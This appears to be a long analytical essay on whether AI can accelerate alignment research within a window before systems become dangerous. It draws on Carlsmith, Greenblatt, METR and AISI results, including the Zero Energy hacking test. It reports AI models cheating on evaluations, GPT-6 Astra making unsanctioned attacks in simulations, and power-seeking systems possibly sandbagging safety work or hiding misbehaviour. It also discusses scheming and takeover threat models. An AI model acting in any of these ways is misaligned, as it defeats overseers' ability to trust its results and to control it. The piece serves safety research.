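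Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. AI speeds up a company fourfold if the company would be just as happy to lose all AI help and instead have its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speedup by this standard.

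OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and reported the results in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its compute. A researcher who would give up 40 percent of headcount thinks that six people with agents are about as productive as ten without, so agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. Research would speed up by less than that because some effort is duplicated. If speed grows with the square root of labour, research would be about 1.3 times as fast.

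Counting output instead of asking people does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. The discussion of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa on what an eightfold increase could mean includes a useful limit. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, no coding tool could more than double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, they now write much more code for each useful result, for instance by testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

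### From long tasks to faster research

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

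A long time horizon does not translate directly into fast research. Going from one hour to 27 takes almost five doublings. If each doubling automates 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, as Tadepalli estimates, AI should by now have taken over about 99 percent of the research tasks it could not do in March 2025. METR's two sets of tasks differ, so this calculation is rough, but it would suggest a speed-up far larger than the factor of two at Anthropic.

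One reason is that real assignments are harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. So these agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure for the task length at which agents succeed half the time. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

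The comparison is not exact. OpenAI warns that researchers may give agents a different mix of tasks as the agents improve. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates the progress. But some successes needed human help. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

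Success also varies widely with the type of work. Agents could monitor a training run on their own 79 percent of the time but launch one only 35 percent of the time, and they succeeded at 25 percent of tasks involving code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

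Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much such success rates could speed up research. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and the rest stayed at human speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. But people spend time checking the agents' work and redoing the failures, which lowers the figure. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its usage statistics, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

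Research involves choosing which experiments are worth running as well as writing code. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one researcher told the company that they had no confidence this would last.

The largest speed-ups come from tasks with a single number to improve. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 an unreleased model made it 52 times as fast. Faster code shortens research only to the extent that researchers were waiting for it to run.

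### What is known about alignment research

None of these figures is specific to alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* said in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. It recommends that companies track the difference. They could compare AI's results on safety and capability tasks, or survey safety and capability staff. Randomised trials would also work, but would take much more effort.

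Suppose, as an illustration, that AI makes capability grow 1.7 times as fast throughout the window in the running example, and makes alignment research 1.2 times as fast. AI would cross the window in 14 months instead of 24, and the alignment field would finish 1.4 units instead of 2. The total would be 5.4 units, and the chance of success would be 24 percent, slightly worse than the 26 percent without any AI help. Alignment research would have to go 1.7 times as fast to match that 26 percent, and almost 14 times as fast to reach a threshold of 20 units.

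Companies can also do more alignment research by putting more people on it. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved into the area. In the model, this raises r, the speed of the field without AI, by an amount that depends on OpenAI's share of the field, but it does not show that AI made anyone faster.

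OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on safety monitoring or post-training credited people with every idea they named. Because post-training is largely capability research, the difference may have more to do with the individual projects than with safety.

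*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides more direct evidence about alignment research by testing research judgement. Models read pairs of AI safety research proposals and picked the better one, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those of experienced humans. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the humans 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert and 50 percent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score 60 percent or more about one time in 25, so the result is weak evidence that the model had any useful judgement of these proposals.

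The only standard in TASTE is what other researchers think. They often disagreed at first, so the benchmark's designers had them discuss and revise their scores, then kept only the labels that researchers felt strongly about. The models did not take part in these discussions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But if alignment researchers need a discussion to agree on which proposal is better, it is also hard to train an AI to tell the difference.

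### Which kind of research speeds up first

Without measurements of both multipliers, people have to forecast which one will grow faster. The most detailed attempt is *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, published in January 2026. It forecasts the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research ten times faster than today. The author spent about a week on it and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

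Five of the areas are safety research: interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people cannot easily judge), AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned system) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five are capability research: better algorithms for pre-training, post-training, data generation, efficiency, and the software that turns a model into an agent. The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily, and combined these scores with ratings from three chatbots in a ratio of five to three.

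The weighted average is 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, a gap of 1.24 points. The table shows the average of the published scores for each factor and how much each factor adds to this gap.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Need for labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
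| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Feedback and compute carry more than half of the total weight, but they almost cancel out. Capability researchers get clearer feedback, but much of their work has to wait for chips, while safety researchers can make more use of extra labour. Most of the remaining gap comes from three factors with smaller weights: capability research needs less insight, companies have more reason to automate it, and a misaligned AI would have less reason to sabotage it. The author notes that removing the sabotage factor would not change the conclusion. The gap calculated from the scores would still be 0.94.

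METR's later findings at Anthropic make the forecast look somewhat worse for safety. If abundant labour can double the pace of capability research without running short of compute, the forecast should give compute less weight. Halving that weight would widen the gap from 1.24 to about 2.1 points.

Scores also vary widely around the average within each field. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93 and AI control 5.78, both above pre-training algorithms at 5.37, where limited compute slows progress. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and researchers struggle to tell whether they are making progress. If the research threshold includes a fixed amount of theory, fast progress in other safety areas cannot make up for slow progress in theory.

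In the comments, one reader objected that capability research will increasingly involve the longer tasks. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers need even longer ones to tell whether the next version is better, and each test is slow. A quicker substitute may be less reliable. The reader argued that much alignment research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The objection does not apply to efficiency research, which holds capability constant, or to pre-training, where researchers already have a good, quick measure: how well a model predicts text.

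The reader later agreed that this point was about feedback, so it would affect one of the two factors with the most weight. If the point is right and the feedback scores for post-training, data generation and agent software fall to the safety average of 3.4, the gap between the two fields would halve to about 0.6 points, with capabilities still ahead.

Feedback on safety could also get worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI systems that try to hide misbehaviour, which makes it hard to know whether safety is improving. If researchers observe less misbehaviour, a new training method might be working, or the model might have become better at hiding it. Telling these apart may get harder as models become more capable, so alignment researchers could have their worst feedback late in the window, when AI could otherwise help them most.

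## Whether there is a window between useful and dangerous systems

Every benefit of AI help calculated so far depends on AI becoming useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. If AI becomes dangerous first, there is no window, and the field has to reach the research threshold without AI. In the running example, the field's chance of success would then fall back to 26 percent.

### Carlsmith's two conditions

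Carlsmith defines the window in a 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", his term for using AI labour to make advanced AI less risky. AI development is in what he calls the sweet spot when two conditions hold:

- The most advanced systems could radically improve safety work, if people manage to draw these abilities out.
- The systems have no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. An option counts as realistic if it has more than a trivial chance of success.

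The condition about disempowerment concerns an AI system's capabilities, not its goals. A system meets the condition as long as any attempt it made to seize power would fail, even if it would seize power given the chance.

Carlsmith's sweet spot is the later part of the window, because "radically" requires more than the usefulness level, where AI help only has to be noticeable. Suppose radical help means a tenfold speed-up. If AI speeds up only alignment research, the multiplier in the running example passes 10 less than eight months before AI reaches the danger level, and the field completes 12 of the window's 17 units in those months. If AI speeds up capability research equally, AI crosses the same range in two weeks, and the field completes less than one unit.

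The threshold model counts only alignment research, but Carlsmith's idea of safety work also includes using AI to measure how risky a system is or to help governments agree to hold back development. He notes that these uses may have different sweet spots. For example, AI might be good enough to help with negotiations before it is good enough to do alignment research.

Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use the systems they can already handle safely to learn to handle more capable ones, which then do further safety work. He wants people to keep the safety loop ahead, either by speeding it up or by using it to restrain the capability loop. In the model, speeding up the safety loop means raising the ratio of the alignment multiplier to the capability multiplier. Restraint slows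 capability growth, but the safety loop also depends on better AI. If capability stopped growing at the end of year 5 in the running example, the alignment multiplier would stay at 5.5.

Carlsmith calls the range past the danger level the "spicy zone". AI systems in this zone can still do safety work, but they could also disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. The risk is greater if there are more routes to power, if each route is easier, or if a few systems could succeed without help from others. The threshold model treats this gradual increase in risk as a single point. Carlsmith expects that developers who build superintelligent agents will have to enter the zone eventually, because he doubts that precautions alone can make such agents safe.

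### What a plan that relies on the window assumes

A plan to do most alignment research inside the window rests on four premises:

1. AI reaches the usefulness level before the danger level.
2. AI takes long enough to get from one to the other.
3. People can draw out the abilities that alignment research needs.
4. Developers spend those abilities on safety.

Carlsmith says it is not clear that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot, where AI systems are useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous, and he seriously worries that there may not be one.

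Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, the window between the two may be short. AI could cross a wide range of capability in very little time, as in the two-week example above. The length of the window depends on the distance between the two capability levels, the normal speed of progress and people's ability to slow it down. This is one reason Carlsmith suggests saving some of that ability for the window.

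A system may also have abilities that nobody can get it to use. Reviewers might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or a power-seeking system might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other things. If people could get only half of the research that AI could add, the total in the running example would fall from 21 units to 13.5.

Developers may have AI that can speed up alignment research but use it for something else, such as advancing capabilities, which brings in revenue. If half of the AI labour available for alignment went elsewhere, the total would again be about 13.5 units, ignoring diminishing returns.

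A person can find each premise likely and still expect only a modest benefit. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 41 percent. If the chance of success is 44 percent when they all hold and 26 percent otherwise, the overall chance is 33 percent, only seven points higher than with no AI help. This calculation treats every failure as complete, but people might draw out some of the abilities, or developers might use some of them for safety, so partial failures would reduce the benefit less.

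### The argument that no window exists

Critics of the plan dispute the premise that AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous. They argue that real progress on alignment requires a deep understanding of how minds form goals and how a system might deceive its overseers, as well as good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. A system with these abilities, running quickly and in many copies, might already be able to defeat human precautions or design a successor that could. A system good enough to do the research but too weak to rebel would therefore be unlikely. Even if one were built, the critics expect that companies competing to build more capable systems would not stop there.

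The critics add that such a system would discover that its goals differ from its developers'. Instructions often conflict, and a system that had to ask about every conflict would get nothing done, so it must learn to settle them itself. A system that is good at this, and that spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI, would probably apply the same skill to its own motives.

A system's discovery that it is misaligned does not close the window by itself. Carlsmith's second condition allows for a system that knows it is misaligned, provided it cannot win, and the people who hope to use such systems mostly assume that the systems will know. But the discovery makes it harder to get honest work from the system, so it threatens the plan mainly by weakening the premise that people can draw out the system's abilities.

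The claim that useful and dangerous abilities arrive together is harder to assess. Nobody has built a system that can do the hardest alignment research, so there is no direct evidence about what else such a system could do. The claim is most plausible if alignment needs a few insights that are beyond the reach of the best human researchers. If alignment needs a very large amount of ordinary research, many systems that are each less capable than a top expert could contribute a lot.

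According to Carlsmith, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, held an even more pessimistic view as of early 2024. They thought humanity should first find ways to enhance human cognition, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave solving alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. In a threshold model, this means neither today's researchers nor any AI they could safely use can produce the kind of research the threshold requires. Human enhancement would probably take a long time, so the view implies a long halt to AI development.

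Leahy and colleagues made a related charge in 2024, which Carlsmith quotes. They argue that plans of this kind make an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI for research. In their view, a plan to get alignment from that research assumes that alignment has already been solved, without explaining how.

The objection is strong against a plan to hand alignment to powerful AI and hope for the best. It is weaker against using AI inside the window, where precautions temporarily substitute for alignment. But precautions are no longer enough once systems reach the danger level, so a defender of the window still has to explain how research done before that point will make the systems beyond it trustworthy.

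Carlsmith bases his answer partly on the weakness of the alternatives. He doubts that the world will manage a long global pause, and he thinks that giving up on AI labour now would throw away the most powerful tool available. He therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on plans that rely only on human researchers or only on restraint. This is a good reason to try to use the window, but not evidence that it exists.

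### A narrower first target

Much of the disagreement is about how much alignment research people have to finish before they can trust AI with the rest. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes that people first aim to hand safety work over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. These systems should not be qualitatively smarter than top human experts. They need to have no hidden plans to take power, accept correction from humans, and make a real effort on open-ended tasks whose results people can't easily check. They do not have to share all human values or stay safe at every level of intelligence.

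The systems would then improve the alignment of their successors, which would do the same for theirs. Greenblatt hopes that a good enough start would make this process correct itself, because a trustworthy system would help find and fix its own flaws. He guesses that a well-prepared handover followed by about a month's lead over outside threats would succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

In the threshold model, Greenblatt's proposal splits the research threshold into a part that people must finish before the handover and a part that trusted AI can finish afterwards. Suppose the full threshold is 20 units, but only 8 must be finished before the handover. If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, the field in the running example finishes only 6 units and still fails. If the capability multiplier is only the square root of the alignment multiplier, the field finishes 9.3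 units and succeeds, although it would have failed if all 20 were required before the handover.

Greenblatt concedes to the critics that once people have fully handed over the work, they can no longer rely on precautions, because the systems could do great harm if they were misaligned. Full automation of safety research therefore happens in Carlsmith's spicy zone, outside the window. Inside the window, AI can do a large amount of supervised work towards making the handover safe, and people can hand over some tasks earlier than others.

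Some critics think that no one knows how to give any AI a specific goal, so they see the narrower target as hardly narrower. They expect that a method that reliably gave a human-level system the right goals would require such a deep understanding of minds that most of the work would carry over to superintelligence. In that case, nearly all 20 units must be done before the handover. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks that ordinary machine-learning research, with a lot of AI help, could be enough to make the first systems trustworthy.

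Anthropic published a similar view in 2025, arguing that developers could align early human-level systems well enough without any deep breakthrough, by repeatedly testing them and correcting what goes wrong. It admitted that this approach gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and warned that reusing the same tests will select for systems that pass them, making the tests less informative.

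The systems Greenblatt is aiming for would need to anticipate safety problems, make good strategic decisions under great uncertainty and reason well about confusing conceptual questions. They would have to do this where feedback is poor, whereas AI has so far improved fastest where feedback is good. By the time AI is wise enough to take over the work, it may therefore be far beyond human experts in other areas.

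If the handover requires, for example, a system that learns as efficiently as a top human expert, that system will probably be far superhuman at most things, because it can train on much more data than any person. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that AI can make up for weaker learning with more data and other advantages, but says this is unclear. If he is wrong, the first system fit to take over safety research might also be one of the hardest to trust.

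### Uneven abilities

A single capability scale hides this problem, because it makes every ability rise together. Suppose instead that R is a system's ability at alignment research and P is its ability to take power. The window is open at any time t when

R(t) ≥ R\* and P(t) < P\*

where R\* is the research ability that makes AI useful and P\* is the ability at which it becomes dangerous. Nothing guarantees that R reaches R\* before P reaches P\*. The order depends partly on what developers train their systems to do, so two developers could have windows of different lengths, or one could have a window and the other none.

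John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised Carlsmith's scheme along these lines in a discussion of the essay. He accepted a single scale as a reasonable simplification for a toy model, but had more trouble with the "safety range", meaning the highest capability that a developer can handle safely. This could mean what a company could handle if it did everything right, or what it could handle with its actual habits and internal confusion, and the two may be very far apart. Each company also has its own range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Wentworth also questioned why Carlsmith separates progress on safety from restraint on capability, since few actions affect only one.

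More broadly, Wentworth complained that the essay sorts people's worries about using AI for safety, not the ways future systems might fail. Carlsmith agreed that the essay might lean too heavily on the existing debate. He replied that he had left out several of the missing details to keep the model simple, and had acknowledged them in an earlier essay. He also found it natural to compare two things that affect each other, because risk rises with capability and people's ability to make AI safe has to keep up. He asked Wentworth which considerations or mistakes the scheme had led him to miss.

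A model of a single careful developer leaves out differences between developers, which can bring the deadline forward. In the running example, suppose five developers would each have a two-year window, except that one handles its systems so badly that its danger level comes a year earlier. The deadline for everyone is then the end of year 5, not year 6. If AI speeds up only alignment research, the field will have finished 6.6 units by then instead of 21.

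The timing of useful abilities matters just as much. Carlsmith worries that AI will become good at capability research well before it becomes good at safety work. Suppose AI in the running example starts to help with alignment six months later than expected, while the danger level stays the same. At the same growth rate, the alignment multiplier reaches 13 instead of 30, and the total falls from 21 units to about 11.

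### Models that do research and break into networks

Recent tests of hacking ability are the clearest example of a useful ability and a dangerous one growing together. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reports testing the two models on Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network. AISI had not deliberately built in a way to break into the network. It gave the models a goal and left them to work without human help.

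Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. An alignment researcher would want the same skills in an AI assistant, so this gives some support to the critics' claim that useful and dangerous abilities arrive together. The support is limited because an alignment researcher may never find out whether a theory is right, unlike a hacker, who quickly sees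 whether an attack has worked.

Progress has been fast. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier test, on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If a specialist institute can be this wrong about a test it designed, a developer that plans to keep its systems just below the danger level may not notice when they reach it. Carlsmith also mentions the worry that people will struggle to tell whether they are in the sweet spot.

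The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody defended the network during the attacks. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he did not think the test showed that they could evade a skilled security team.

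An outside evaluation found a similar mix of strength and weakness. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

### Whether the window has opened

If "useful" means noticeably useful, the window has probably opened. METR thinks AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's capability progress, and alignment researchers can use the same general tools. In the running example, the field would be less than four months into the window if the alignment multiplier were 1.7, though the real multiplier may be lower.

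The strongest form of the no-window argument is probably false, because AI already gives alignment researchers some help and has not disempowered anyone. The critics can reply that this help is with the easy parts of the research, whereas their argument is about systems that could do the hard parts. Carlsmith's sweet spot also requires radical improvement, which no published measurement comes close to showing.

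Whether AI has already passed the danger level depends on the harm. OpenAI has a formal level for cyberattacks called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at this level. It now rates both Astra models Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating.

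AI is also contributing to real damage. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The article also describes a major AI-fuelled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. AI has therefore already passed the danger threshold for serious but recoverable cyber harm.

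The danger level in the threshold model is higher, because it requires an irreversible catastrophe caused by a misaligned system. Breaking into a company's network would be one step towards that. A system that wanted to disempower humanity would also have to avoid detection, keep running while people tried to stop it, and gain so much power that humanity could not recover. The Zero Energy test did not measure these other abilities. AISI's results make it more likely that the danger level is close, but they do not show that AI has reached it.

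The motives of AI systems matter more as their capabilities approach the danger level. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that oversteps its task in a simulation is not necessarily seeking power. But if this pattern continued past the danger level, people would be relying on the restraint of systems that had become less restrained as they became more capable.

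### How precautions move the danger level

Carlsmith's second condition refers to the precautions people have taken, so the danger level depends partly on those precautions. A system that could cause a catastrophe in a poorly defended world may be unable to in a well-defended one. Better precautions therefore raise the danger level and widen the window.

How much this helps depends on what AI speeds up. Suppose that, in the running example, precautions raise the danger level by the capability the field would gain in six months of unaided research, and the multipliers keep growing at the same rate.

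| What AI speeds up | Extra time in the window | Total units before | Total units after | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 6 months | 21 | 45 | 55% |
| Both equally | 4 days | 6 | 6.5 | 27% |

If AI speeds up only alignment research, the extra six months more than double the total amount of alignment research done, because they come when that research is fastest. If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, capability grows too fast for the same precautions to add much time.

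The same comparison gives a rough rule for dividing effort between precautions and alignment research. When AI speeds up only alignment research, the field produces 30 units a year at the danger level, so putting one unit of work into precautions is worthwhile if it delays the arrival of the danger level by more than 12 days. When AI speeds up both equally, the same work has to raise the danger level by a year of unaided capability research. The rule counts only the extra research, but precautions can also limit the damage if something goes wrong earlier.

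Precautions can also slow research down, for example by restricting what AI systems may do. Suppose the precautions in the table reduced the field's research during the window by a third. If AI sped up only alignment research, the window would still yield 27 units of research, compared with 17 without the precautions. If AI sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, the yield would fall from 2 units to 1.7, so the wider window would produce less research than the narrower one.

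AI itself can strengthen precautions. Carlsmith suggests using it to improve computer security across society, detect AI systems acting without permission and develop better defences against biological weapons. The safety loop can therefore work in two ways: AI labour can help finish the research before systems reach the danger level, and it can raise that level.

The level can also fall. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually trail the best private models by several months. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Help Net Security reports that Haigh now puts it at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A developer's safeguards do little once other people can run an equally capable model without them. The precautions that still work then are the ones potential victims take, such as fixing security flaws within hours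 instead of days.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay noticed that almost all of its examples of AI helping with alignment involve limiting what AI systems can do, not shaping their motives. If the research threshold is mainly about motives, the field could use AI to make the window much wider and still reach dangerous systems before finishing the research needed to handle them.

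## When AI-produced research is wrong and nobody notices

The totals so far include all research, as if every unit were correct and relevant to making AI safe. Some AI-produced research will look convincing but be wrong, and some will be correct but irrelevant. The soundness factor, q, is the share of AI-produced research that is both correct and relevant. If the window yields W units, only q × W count towards the research threshold.

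In the running example, when AI speeds up only alignment research, the field does 4 units before the window opens and 17 inside it. If q is one half, the 17 units count as only 8.5, and the true total is 12.5. But the field believes it has 21 units and has passed a threshold of 20. To pass it, about 94 percent of the research in the window would have to be sound. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units, the field would put its chance of success at 44 percent when it is really 37 percent. These figures treat all the research in the window as AI-produced. People would have done about two of the 17 units anyway, and if all of that work is sound, the true total is 13.5.

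Unsound alignment research also affects the race with capability research. METR's estimate for Anthropic measures how fast the models improve, so it already excludes capability research that led nowhere, whereas a count of finished alignment research includes unsound work. The capability multiplier should therefore be compared with q times the alignment multiplier. If AI speeds up both fields equally and half of the alignment research is unsound, the window yields one unit instead of two. The total is then 5 units, fewer than the 6 the field would produce without AI.

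### Why a hidden shortfall is worse than a visible one

If the field knew it had only 12.5 units, developers could try to hold AI just below the danger level, where the field produces 30 units a year. If they succeed and half of that research is sound, the field makes up the missing 7.5 units in six months. But a field that believes it has 21 units sees no reason to wait, so developers build the dangerous system. If nobody can slow AI down, knowing the true count matters much less, because AI reaches the danger level at the end of year 6 whatever people believe.

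*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, where scheming means pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers who find no way to align the next agent will know they have failed, but if the assessment contains errors that nobody notices, they will have failed while confident that they succeeded. This can happen even if no AI tries to sabotage the work.

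The danger also adds up over generations. If each assessment had an independent 5 percent chance of containing a fatal hidden error, the chance of ten generations without one would be about 60 percent.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, was chief scientist at AISI and now runs research at the nonprofit Resolution. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that developers notice when a capability experiment produces a weak model and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

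Irving also expects a significant change when models become better than the people supervising them, and all the existing evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. As an example of training that failed to carry over, he described a model his team at DeepMind had around 2022. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. That failure was easy to see and did little harm, so the team could learn from it.

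Physicists gave up the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, only when later experiments and theory contradicted it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on such corrections, because the evidence of a mistake might be a catastrophe.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

The likely size of q depends on how well people can check the work. Carlsmith divides research into "number-go-up" work, which people judge by a clear score, "normal science", which they judge mainly by experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

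AI already does well at alignment research when there is a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct known faults in a model, such as deception or flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and started again. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and were given up to eight hours to develop an idea. But the humans had only one attempt each, while the agents could improve their methods over many rounds. The result shows that AI can raise safety scores, but how much safer the models became depends on how well those scores measure safety.

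Even a clear score can be misleading if the model cheats on the test. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's June 2026 attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

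Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work because people have a good record of judging research in fields like physics and biology, where an interpretation has to fit the data and predict new results. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can repeat experiments at computer speed, change almost anything about a model and look directly at its internal workings.

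Conceptual research is the hardest to check. Examples include working out how a future system might deceive people, defining what an agent is, and building the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people have to evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so it counts as normal science. Philosophers, forecasters and political thinkers rarely get such a test in time, and they still disagree about many of their main questions. The lack of timely tests is also why the January 2026 forecast rated the quality of feedback so much lower for safety research than for capability research.

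Carlsmith describes several ways that checking an AI's work can fail even when the AI has no hidden goals. The work may appeal to the reviewers' biases, the AI may cheat on the test, or the reviewers may have no idea how to judge the result. Reviewers also usually know that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they may have much less evidence that an AI was.

### Carlsmith's reasons for hope

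Carlsmith nevertheless thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. The first systems he wants to use only have to match the best human researchers, so reviewers would be checking human-level work rather than a superintelligence's.

He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build such systems mostly through experimental research, even though the systems would have to be good at conceptual work. People don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and the same may be true of conceptual work.

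Once AI can do experimental alignment research, people can use much of it to improve how they check research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI assistant helps people find them. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. Such tests let researchers estimate q, at least in areas where somebody already knows the answer.

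Companies have a reason to work on this problem because they want AI to do biology, product design and capability research, all of which involve judging work that has no simple score. Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into it, and some of their solutions should carry over to alignment. But he worries that the solutions could come too late, when systems are already much more dangerous.

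### Mistakes that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, partly because they think people will find AI's mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Developers train AI on human approval, so training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will be ones no human would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI can also produce so much work that reviewers rush.

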